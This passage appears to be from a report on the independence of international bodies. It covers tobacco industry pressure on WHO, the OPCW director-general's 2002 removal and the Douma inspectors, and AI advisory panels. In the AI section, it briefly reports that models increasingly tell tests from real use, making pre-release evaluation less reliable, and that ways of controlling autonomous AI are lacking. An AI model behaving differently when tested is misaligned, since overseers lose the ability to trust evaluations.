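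Officials could not publicly criticise the governments that employed them, but campaigners could. Groups from many countries formed the Framework Convention Alliance, which handed out a newsletter at the talks with a "Dirty Ashtray" award for delegations it accused of weakening the treaty. WHO's staff gave the groups information and encouragement, and the groups made it embarrassing for governments to act on the industry's behalf. Campaigners could also be blunter about the tobacco companies. On the day of the Zeltner report, Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids accused them of "subterfuge, deception, and guile" (Myers, 2000, in *Statement*).

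The risk in this division of labour is that officials who rely on campaigners may start to favour their view, and WHO sympathised with the campaigners, unlike the companies, from the start. WHO also had its own interest in the treaty. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) describes it as central to the agency's efforts to regain its strategic importance. In this case, an ambitious secretariat and the public happened to want the same thing. Barnett and Finnemore warn that this isn't always so, since bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules. One of their cases is the UN Secretariat's failure to recommend an intervention in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide.

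Member states adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in May 2003, and it took effect in 2005. The secretariat might have wanted a stronger treaty. Several rich countries resisted a complete ban on advertising, and the final text requires one only as far as a country's constitution allows. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it. It's also hard to tell how much the staff contributed, because the industry had other troubles by then, including the lawsuits that had exposed its papers.

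Other secretariats have had much less freedom to act. Biermann recalls in *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* that his project found the UN climate secretariat in a "straitjacket" in 2009, because governments disagreed so sharply that they let it do very little. After the Copenhagen summit failed that year, governments had lost their collective leadership and allowed the secretariat more freedom. Brundtland had an advantage over the climate secretariat because most governments had no cigarette company to protect.

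### Article 5.3 and the later rules

The negotiators wrote some of the Zeltner committee's concerns into the treaty. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. In November 2008, governments adopted guidelines for applying it. According to TobaccoTactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, these cover officials and employees at every level of government, and anyone acting on their behalf, if their work could affect tobacco policy. Under the guidelines, governments should meet tobacco companies only when necessary and do so openly, refuse partnerships with them, and keep people with industry ties out of policymaking. They should treat state-owned tobacco companies the same way.

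Governments are supposed to enforce these rules on themselves, which works badly where the state makes cigarettes. The Chinese government owns the world's largest cigarette manufacturer, and officials from its tobacco administration have sat on China's delegations to treaty meetings.

The evidence on results is discouraging but imprecise. In *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO*, Ngo (2013) reports Zeltner saying that little had changed since his report and that the manipulation continued. Bialous (2019), in *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour*, found that neither the treaty nor the guidelines had completely prevented interference. A 2023 editorial, *Tobacco industry accountability*, describes companies still paying for favourable research and lobbying through front groups. However, no rule against lobbying could prevent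 it completely, and nobody knows how much interference there would have been without Article 5.3. Companies that keep trying may also be succeeding less often.

WHO's rules on advisers have improved more clearly. When Vettorazzi worked with the pesticide panel, advisers did not have to declare conflicts of interest. By 2000, Herrman was asking them to disclose any consultancy in the past two years for a company with a commercial interest in the subject. An honest answer to that question would have revealed CORESTA's involvement. The Zeltner committee wanted advisers to list all their significant financial interests, because advisers asked only about conflicts can decide for themselves what counts as one. It also wanted penalties for concealment and a two-year ban on former staff contacting WHO on behalf of a tobacco company.

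WHO now routinely collects declarations of interest from its experts, but this does not ensure that it acts on them or publishes them. In 2010 journalists reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's advice on pandemic influenza had been paid by companies that sold influenza drugs, and that WHO had not published these ties with the advice. A later independent review found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed WHO's decisions, but criticised how the agency handled conflicts of interest.

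In 2016 the member states adopted a single set of rules, the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, for WHO's dealings with companies, charities, foundations and universities. WHO must check who is behind an organisation before working with it, and must not deal with the tobacco industry or with groups that further the industry's interests. An early test came in 2017, when Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new foundation for a "smoke-free world". WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. This case was easy because the company had announced its funding. A check of documents might well have cleared the growers' association and Vettorazzi's institute, which had not announced their industry funding.

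### Donors and borrowed staff

In the Vettorazzi affair, an outside body paid for someone to work at WHO, which was in effect an undeclared secondment. The Zeltner committee recommended that WHO refuse staff sponsored or funded by the tobacco industry, and review its use of outside money for setting standards. The 2016 rules prohibit secondments from companies. Foundations, universities and charities can still lend staff under conditions, including a time limit and a ban on managerial or sensitive posts.

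Donors can also influence a programme without placing anyone in it. In the early 1990s, WHO's tobacco programme got about $80,000 a year from the regular budget and $600,000 every two years from a Japanese foundation, so one donor supplied nearly four-fifths of that money. Philip Morris had planned in 1989 to explore ways of "containing" the programme's private funding. WHO halved the programme's share of the foundation's money for 1994–95 and then removed it, moving the funds to leprosy, and the staff never learned why. The committee tried to find out whether the industry had played a part, but WHO had destroyed many of the budget files and could not find others.

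Leprosy is a worthy cause, and the decision may have been innocent. But a programme that depends on one donor can end without anyone having to argue that its work is wrong. Its staff know this, and may avoid subjects that would upset the donor.

By the early 2020s, member states' fixed dues covered less than a fifth of WHO's budget, and donors still earmarked most of the rest for purposes they chose. Smaller bodies can be just as dependent on donors. Biermann notes that four countries provided 77% of the income of the secretariat that assesses global biodiversity. Their payments did not depend on its findings, but he wonders what would happen if an assessment went strongly against the donors' interests.

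Earmarked money does not always lead to capture. A government that pays for polio vaccination usually shares WHO's goal, and may be more willing to pay if it can see the result. Without the Japanese foundation, WHO would have had almost no tobacco programme in the early 1990s. Earmarking mostly harms the overall balance of WHO's work, because a donor can increase the work on one disease without asking WHO to cut back on others.

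In 2022 member states agreed to raise their dues in stages, aiming to cover half of WHO's core budget by about 2030. This would give the director-general more money for work that no donor wants to fund. Governments would still have power over the agency. The 2016 rules don't cover them, and they can lend it staff, withhold dues or remove an official they dislike, as they did at the chemical weapons organisation. When the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, it recalled its government employees and contractors working there.

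## The chemical weapons organisation, its removed director and its dissenting inspectors

Governments can influence an international official more simply than a tobacco company can, because governments choose the head of the organisation, pay its bills and vote on its work. In April 2002 the United States used its money and its allies' votes to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and check that member states destroy their weapons. In 2019 two of its own inspectors challenged its findings about an attack in Syria.

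### The rules for international officials

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and UN staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government, and bars member states from trying to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints staff mainly for their efficiency, competence and integrity, with some regard to spreading jobs among countries. The OPCW is not a UN agency, but its convention has close equivalents of both articles.

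Officials also have immunity, so national courts can't try them for what they do in their jobs. Without it, a country that disliked an inspection could prosecute the inspector. Immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, and the organisation can normally waive it. The organisation is also immune, so the OPCW's staff, like WHO's, take employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva.

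Fixed terms give the head of an organisation some further protection. The OPCW's director-general serves four years and may have one more term, so governments that regret their choice can refuse to renew it but must wait until the first term ends. In March 2002 the organisation's legal adviser concluded that the convention had no provision for ending a term early (OPCW, *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser’s Opinion* (2002)). The adviser worked for Bustani, who had an obvious interest in that answer, but the convention indeed contains no such clause. Most other staff may stay for only seven years in total (OPCW (2003)), so they don't depend on the organisation for a whole career, but they must think about their next employer, which may be a government.

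### The case against Bustani

Member states re-elected Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. In February 2001 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, wrote to him that the OPCW's accomplishments were "very impressive". By January 2002 American officials were asking Brazil to recall him. In a letter to foreign ministers, printed in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), Bustani said Brazil had called the request inappropriate and said it had no say in his future.

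The United States accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and of undermining the Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee the staff. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that he was also accused of threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. A US official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee. The OPCW was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year, which Bustani blamed on small budgets and late payments by members, including the United States.

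Outside observers were divided. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organisation. Scott attributed about a quarter of the American complaints to the lack of money and found that none of them was a legal ground for dismissal. Trevor Findlay of VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, called the American campaign ham-fisted but thought the OPCW's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired".

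Bustani's own conduct also gave his critics an argument against him. On 5 April he wrote to foreign ministers that he would not give special treatment to the largest contributors. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other members that on the same day Bustani had privately offered to let Washington choose an American to replace Gee. Mahley's speech, in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, quotes from the written offer, which the United States refused. If the quotation is fair, Bustani was publicly defending the independence of his staff while privately offering the second most senior post in exchange for keeping his own.

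Bustani thought Iraq was the real reason for the campaign. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was claiming that the country still had chemical weapons. His experts had told him that Iraq's weapons no longer existed. John Bolton, the US under-secretary of state who led the campaign, replies in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* that Bustani only "made that argument after we invaded". This is wrong, because Disarmament Diplomacy quotes a State Department official ridiculing the same argument in March 2002, a year before the invasion.

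The best evidence for Bustani's explanation comes from Avis Bohlen, then Bolton's deputy. According to the Sun Journal, she told the Associated Press that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide that Bustani had to go. But she also said that the idea of removing him had not started with Bolton, and she thought Bustani should have consulted Washington about Iraq. It seems likely that several American officials were already tired of Bustani and that the Iraq initiative made them decide to remove him.

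In March 2002 Bolton went to The Hague and, by Bustani's account, gave him 24 hours to resign and told him, "We know where your kids live." Bustani had two sons in New York. Two former colleagues and his son-in-law confirmed to The Intercept for *We Know Where Your Kids Live* (2018) that he had told them about the remark at the time. Gordon Vachon, an aide who was in the room, remembered a veiled threat to Bustani's reputation but could not recall whether Bolton mentioned the children. The White House did not deny the account outright but pointed to Bolton's memoir, which describes the offer of "a gracious and dignified exit".

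### Forty-eight votes out of 145

The United States first tried to remove Bustani through the Executive Council, where a motion of no confidence got 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The motion needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all the council's members, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against. The United States then called a special session of all member states, where the two-thirds was calculated only from votes for and against. Bustani warned foreign ministers that abstaining there would help to remove him.

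On 22 April, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Abstentions did not count, so the 48 made up 87% of the vote but only a third of the OPCW's 145 members. The motion would have failed if 18 of the abstaining countries had voted no.

Money probably explains many of the abstentions, and some of the votes in favour. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats feared that Japan would follow, and the two countries together supplied almost half the budget. One European diplomat, quoted by The Intercept (2016), thought many governments had accepted the removal because the alternative was an American withdrawal and the collapse of the organisation. Britain gave a different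 reason: Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of council members (Hansard (2002)). That was true, although the American campaign had helped to bring it about. (In the same month governments also replaced the chair of the UN's climate science panel, another person Washington wanted gone.)

Before the vote, Bustani told delegates that keeping him would cost the unpaid half of that year's €12 million American contribution, and asked whether €6 million was too high a price for independence (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002). Divided equally among the other 144 members, the €6 million would have come to about €42,000 each. But the United States could have withheld its full contribution the next year, and inspectors would have struggled to check American weapons sites without American cooperation.

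### A ruling without a return

Bustani took the OPCW to the ILO Administrative Tribunal in July 2002. The organisation argued that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that a decision to end an official's appointment early is administrative, even if the organisation's highest body makes it for political reasons.

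The judges accepted that the members had called the special session correctly, but found the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". They said a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, because officials whom the members could dismiss at will would be exposed to pressure and political change. They added that removal might be lawful for grave misconduct, but only if an independent and impartial body first heard the official's defence. Bustani had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, and the United States had declined.

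This standard means that members may have to keep an honest but poor manager for up to four years. That is a real problem for a small organisation with urgent work, as the United States roughly argued. But if members could end a director's term as soon as they lost confidence, the term would not be fixed, and a large contributor can do a lot to weaken that confidence.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, minus what the OPCW had paid him when he left, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he meant to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries.

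Bustani did not ask for his job back, and he could hardly have returned to it, because the members had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to a four-year term a year before the judgment. To reinstate Bustani, the OPCW would have had to remove Pfirter early, which is what the judges had condemned in Bustani's case. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, describes the head of an international organisation as having a "dual aspect", as both an employee and the holder of an office. The tribunal could compensate the employee for a broken contract, but it could not make governments work with him or pay their dues.

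The OPCW paid the damages out of a budget that all its members share, so the penalty also fell on the seven that had voted to keep him. Three ambassadors had calculated before the vote that ending his appointment would cost €217,335, so the members knew that dismissal was fairly cheap. They didn't change the rules afterwards. Pfirter's contract, set out in the OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), let him resign with six months' notice but did not mention removal.

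### What the Douma inspectors objected to

On 7 April 2018 an attack reportedly killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but the mission had no authority to decide who was responsible. It published an interim report on 6 July 2018 and a final report on 1 March 2019. The final report found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

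Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had written most of the first draft of the interim report. The draft ran to more than 100 pages, and managers published a 34-page version while the mission did further work on the rest. Whelan left when his contract expired that August. After the final report appeared, he wrote to the director-general, Fernando Arias, about two omissions. He describes them in an article for The Grayzone, a website that campaigned on his behalf (Whelan 2026). He says that German toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths, and that certain chlorine compounds in samples from the scene were at levels found in nature. He says his complaint was about scientific bias in the investigation, not about whether a chemical attack had happened.

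ScheerPost (2026), which sides with Whelan, reports that the OPCW later admitted to the tribunal that it had withheld the Germans' opinion and the fact that it had consulted them. If so, the omission is hard to defend. The OPCW points out that the mission did most of its analysis after Whelan left. The mission may have found good reasons to set the opinion aside, but it could have given them in the report.

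The other inspector, Ian Henderson, studied two gas cylinders found in Douma. He concluded that they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. Arias said the mission left out his assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit (SABC News). Managers told Henderson to pass the study to a new OPCW team with the power to identify attackers. Arias's explanation is only partly convincing, since the mission had itself asked three experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy to assess the cylinders. The OPCW later found that Henderson had not seen all of the mission's evidence, including witness interviews, laboratory results and the three experts' assessments, and this is a better reason for leaving out his study.

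### How the documents got out

Henderson's assessment appeared in May 2019 on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics sceptical of the chemical attacks. In October, Whelan presented his evidence under the name "Alex" to a sympathetic panel in Brussels. Bustani took part and has supported the inspectors since. WikiLeaks published one internal email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, according to al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019).

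Arias opened an inquiry in July 2019 into the release of Henderson's assessment. His deputy oversaw it, and external investigators interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson and Whelan Inspectors A and B and finds that both committed "deliberate and premeditated" breaches. It also says there was too little evidence to show that either man gave the assessment to the website. Henderson refused to cooperate with the inquiry, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW would not accept.

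The table compares the inquiry's findings with what the two men have said, including Henderson's statement to a UN meeting in January 2020, which United Nations (2020) summarises.

| | The inspector's account | The OPCW's account |
|---|---|---|
| Whelan's part in the investigation | He planned its scientific work and was the chief author of its report. | He stayed at the Damascus command post because he lacked field training, and he agreed in writing to the interim report. |
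| Whelan's later contacts with staff | He wanted colleagues to help him tell Arias about suppressed evidence. | He discussed highly protected information with people who had no need to know it, and tried to recruit staff to a campaign against the final report. |
| Henderson's part in the investigation | By July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. | He was not a member of the mission. He gave it minor support, such as taking measurements and helping to process the cylinders. |
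| Henderson's study | He said he gave outside academics only public material. | He engaged the academics after the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders, and gave them a USB drive containing highly protected files. |

Arias told member states that the two were not whistleblowers but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Henderson also rejects the label, and said at the UN meeting that he still held the OPCW in the highest regard. Whelan's supporters call him a whistleblower.

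Whelan says he asked repeatedly for a meeting with Arias and got one reply, which reminded him of his secrecy agreement. During the tribunal case he saw an email in which Arias's chief of cabinet passed on an instruction to "not engage with this person". He says that on the day the email was sent he learned he was a suspect in the leak inquiry, and that the OPCW later barred him from working there again. An organisation has good reason not to discuss secret evidence with a former employee it suspects of leaking. But Arias had also received Whelan's complaint before he started the inquiry and imposed the penalty.

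In about November 2025 the ILO tribunal ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured Whelan, and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had first requested. Whelan regards the judgment as a vindication. al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), which is strongly critical of him, argues that it concerned only the disciplinary procedure. The judgment did not decide what happened in Douma, but the law's protection for dissenting officials consists mostly of the right to a fair procedure.

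### The separate question of who attacked Douma

In 2023 the OPCW's team for identifying attackers found that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the Douma attack. This counts heavily against Henderson's theory. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities have given the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents, and its inspectors have visited over 20 suspected weapons sites. The inspectors may still find direct evidence about Douma.

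None of this shows whether managers treated the two inspectors properly. An organisation can reach the right conclusion and still leave out an inconvenient expert or punish a critic unfairly. Whelan's €20,000 doesn't make it more likely that rebels staged the attack. People on both sides have confused how the inspectors were treated with whether the attack was staged, partly because powerful governments wanted particular answers. Three OPCW members had already bombed Syria over Douma. According to al-bab, Russia, Assad's main ally, made points about the cylinders very similar to Henderson's in a letter to the OPCW in April 2019, weeks before his assessment became public.

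### Protecting the office as well as the person

Bustani fared fairly well after his removal. Brazil made him its ambassador in London and later in Paris, and he won his case. The affair did more harm to the office of director-general, because every successor knows that a major contributor can remove them within months and leave the organisation to pay compensation. To protect the office, the members would have to make removal harder before anyone attempts it again. They could require written charges, an independent hearing and then the votes of two-thirds of all members. In 2002 that would have meant 97 votes, about twice what the United States obtained. A financial reserve large enough to cover a year of the largest contributor's dues would also help.

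The OPCW's secrecy rules protect inspectors' work well, since witnesses speak more freely if they stay anonymous, and governments can't put pressure on experts whose names they don't know. But the same rules make it very hard for an individual inspector to dissent publicly. Staff may not disclose confidential information without permission from the director-general, Fernando Arias, so an inspector needs his consent to show outsiders what is wrong with a report that Arias has approved.

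An inspector can properly argue within the team, put objections in writing, refuse to endorse a draft and write privately to the director-general. Whelan did the last of these when he wrote to Arias, but the inquiry cited his letter as a sign that he wanted continued influence over the investigation, which is likely to discourage other inspectors from writing. Henderson was entitled to pass his study to the team that could identify attackers but, if the inquiry's account is accurate, not to give protected files to outside academics after his instructions, even if his engineering was sound. Inspectors who choose their own outside experts can expose witnesses and encourage each government to look for an inspector who agrees with it.

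A tribunal is a weak remedy for someone who follows these rules and gets no answer. In 2025 the ILO tribunal also ruled on the case of Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization official who reported retaliation after the agency withdrew a report within a day of publishing it. The judges did not recognise him as a whistleblower, although the agency's own appeal board had thought he was most likely entitled to protection (Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*). Even Whelan's successful case took about six years and did not change the Douma report.

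The OPCW could instead let inspectors add a short, unsigned technical dissent to a report, once a scientist from outside the secretariat with access to the secret evidence had checked it. The mission would answer the dissent on the next page. Governments would quote whichever page suited them, and some reports would look less decisive. If the Douma report had included such a dissent, readers would have learned in March 2019 that toxicologists doubted chlorine had killed the victims, and why the mission disagreed. They learned about the doubts from leaked documents, without the mission's answer.

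## Scientific panels and secretariats that advise governments on AI

The experts who advise governments on AI mostly summarise what other people have published. They have no power like that of chemical weapons inspectors, who can enter a factory and take samples. Three bodies do much of this work: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the International AI Safety Report, and the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Governments have had a similar body for climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, since 1988. They replaced the scientist who chaired it in April 2002, three days before they dismissed José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

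### Robert Watson and the climate panel

Every six or seven years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks scientists from many countries to review research on climate change. Governments elect its chair. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who held the post from 1997, spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions.

On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo and published it in April 2002. That month the United States backed another candidate, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

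Nobody has shown that the government acted because of the memo. The Bush administration had rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in March 2001 and had its own reasons to want a quieter chair. It left Watson in place until his term ended, 14 months after the memo, which included a question about replacing him "now". Other countries had different motives. Both of the IPCC's chairs so far had come from rich countries, and India campaigned for its candidate, Pachauri. If Washington hoped for a softer panel, it didn't get one. Under Pachauri, the IPCC called global warming "unequivocal" in its 2007 report and attributed it to human activity with more confidence than in its previous report. As with WHO's pesticide panel, the documents prove what an industry wanted but not that it changed the panel's scientific findings. Watson lost an election, so he had no legal claim like Bustani's.

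Governments have more regular influence over the IPCC through its summaries. The scientists write long chapters and a draft Summary for Policymakers, the only part that most ministers' staff will read. Government delegates then spend about a week going through the draft with some of the scientists, sentence by sentence. A sentence passes when no government objects to it. Delegates can delete true statements, but they can't easily insert false ones because the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts their chapter.

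In 2014, for example, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins helped to write a section of the summary on international climate agreements. He complained afterwards that governments had approved it only after cutting almost three-quarters of the text, which left little that could make any of them uncomfortable. The full chapter survived, though far fewer people read it. In exchange, a government that has approved every sentence of a summary can hardly call it foreign propaganda the next year. (It can still leave. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from the IPCC.)

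### The UN panel on AI

No government approves the text of the UN's AI panel. The UN itself has no right to review or approve the findings either, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations over the panel, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. He recalls that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, but that both sides readily agreed to keep the big technology companies at a distance.

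The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who serve three-year terms. The UN Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so once appointed. The rules do not exclude company employees. The panel may not cover military AI, and it may describe evidence but not prescribe policy.

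More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a single list of 40 names. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine objected only to Andrei Neznamov, a manager at Russia's state-owned Sberbank, but could not vote against him separately.

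The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reports that the US also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. That complaint is hard to accept in full, since the UN used an open call with published criteria, which is more transparent than many international appointments. Transparency was a secondary objection, though. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the US rejected any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). At the same meeting the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more international cooperation.

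The members elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It cited an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to use.

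Ressa had told the General Assembly in June that the report would contain "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree tend to move towards the middle. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio explained that each member could read the final text and refuse to sign off. Nobody refused, but if someone had, the report would have recorded the disagreement, so no single member could block it.

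The report therefore presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's mandate was to document disagreements too. The objection has merit because forty experts from 37 countries surely disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, and a minister would benefit from knowing by how much. The scientists' own search for agreement may have weakened the report, although governments did not.

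Critics also disputed the report's emphasis. Tucker and colleagues thought it gave too much space to the newest models and catastrophic risks, which concern some of the panel's best-known members, and too little to the harms of AI already in use. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an essay also published on Tech Policy Press, criticized the report's definition of AI for focusing on what a system can do rather than on who built it that way. The definition does describe machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning a company. But the report devotes a finding to how few companies and countries build the newest models, so the charge of erasing responsibility seems too strong.

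### Undisclosed interests and a review in 2027

The panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN has not published how much each gave, whether it was money or help in kind, or on what conditions. Nor does the report include members' declarations of interest. They are careful to say that this isn't evidence of capture. (The website that published their criticism has also had money from the Omidyar Network, and said so under the article, which is roughly what they want from the panel.)

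The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN panel's approach is closer to the IPCC's. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. When the European Union asked in June how the panel managed its members' ties to technology companies, Ressa described continuing disclosure and strict limits on who may attend meetings and see documents. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can't check any of them.

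That became a problem in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties can range from a past grant to a large shareholding. If the UN had published the declarations and the amounts in February, readers could have judged how much these ties mattered.

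The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review at its 2027–28 session, a few months after the panel presents its next annual report in New York in May 2027. Delegates cannot edit that report, but 40 scientists who want the panel to continue and a secretariat that depends on voluntary contributions will know about the review while they are writing it.

### The International AI Safety Report and the OECD

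The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit in November 2023. It chose Bengio as Chair. According to Kahl, the Chair has authority over the report's scope and the selection of its writers and senior advisers. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page says that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD may each nominate someone to an advisory panel. These nominees advise the Chair on content but have no right to approve it. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024) summarises rules that require the writers to explain where experts disagree and allow the report to include dissenting views.

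The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It warned that AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable. TIME reported that the United States had declined to back this edition after backing the previous one. Under the IPCC's rules, an American objection could have delayed the summary for days or led to the removal of the disputed sentences. The American decision did not change the text of the AI report, though it may have made the report easier for American officials to ignore.

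Britain pays for the report. In April 2025 it announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, to employ researchers and writers for him. The practical reason was that the staff had to answer to Bengio, as Chair, and not to British officials. The law required the government to assess conflicts of interest. A minister later confirmed that it had done so, but did not publish the assessment or a summary of it.

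Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, another nonprofit he founded. The government says the programme's advisers have no role in choosing grants, but it did not answer a House of Lords question about what interests they had declared. Kahl presents all this as a problem for the institutions and not as an accusation against Bengio, and no public evidence suggests that he did anything improper. A more practical problem is that Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so a government that finds the same warning in both reports may count it as two independent opinions when they are only partly independent.

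At the OECD, by contrast, permanent staff write most of the text. The Secretary-General hires them, and the 38 member governments pay for them through dues and voluntary contributions. The staff consult a large network of outside experts suggested by governments, business groups, trade unions and others. Company employees take part openly. When the OECD set up a group on possible AI futures, Francesca Rossi of IBM was one of its three co-chairs.

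Committees of government delegates approve most of the OECD's formal reports by consensus, while some papers are published on their authors' authority alone. In early 2026, the OECD published committee-approved guidance for companies on how to check their AI for harm, and a staff paper with scenarios for 2030 that ranged from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most mental work. Staff can be bolder in the scenarios because, unlike the guidance, they don't commit member governments to anything.

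The United States has also been much less hostile to the OECD than to the UN. Kratsios himself went to Paris in 2019 to endorse the OECD's principles on AI. The United States is a member, can block a consensus there, and doesn't have to negotiate with China or Russia. Washington seems to object mainly to international advice on AI that it can't veto.

| Condition | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | OECD secretariat |
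|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years; company employees may serve | Britain chose the Chair, who selects the writers; company employees have reviewed drafts | The Secretary-General hires staff; company employees may join the expert groups |
| Pay | Members keep their outside jobs; UN bodies employ the support staff, with help from three governments and a private fund | Britain pays, partly through its contract with Mila | Member governments pay dues and can fund extra projects |
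| Access to information | Existing research, with no right to company records | Existing research and reviewers' comments, with no right to company records | Answers from governments and whatever companies volunteer |
| Publication | The members decide | The Chair and writers decide, with advice from governments' nominees | Government delegates approve most formal reports |
| Protection | Fixed terms and legal immunity for official work, though the General Assembly can change the panel's terms | Dissent can go into the report; writers have ordinary employment contracts | Staff can go to the OECD's own tribunal; outside experts can only withdraw |

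All three have poor access to information from companies. A company can decline to tell any of them about a model it uses internally, and they would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

### Whether company employees should serve

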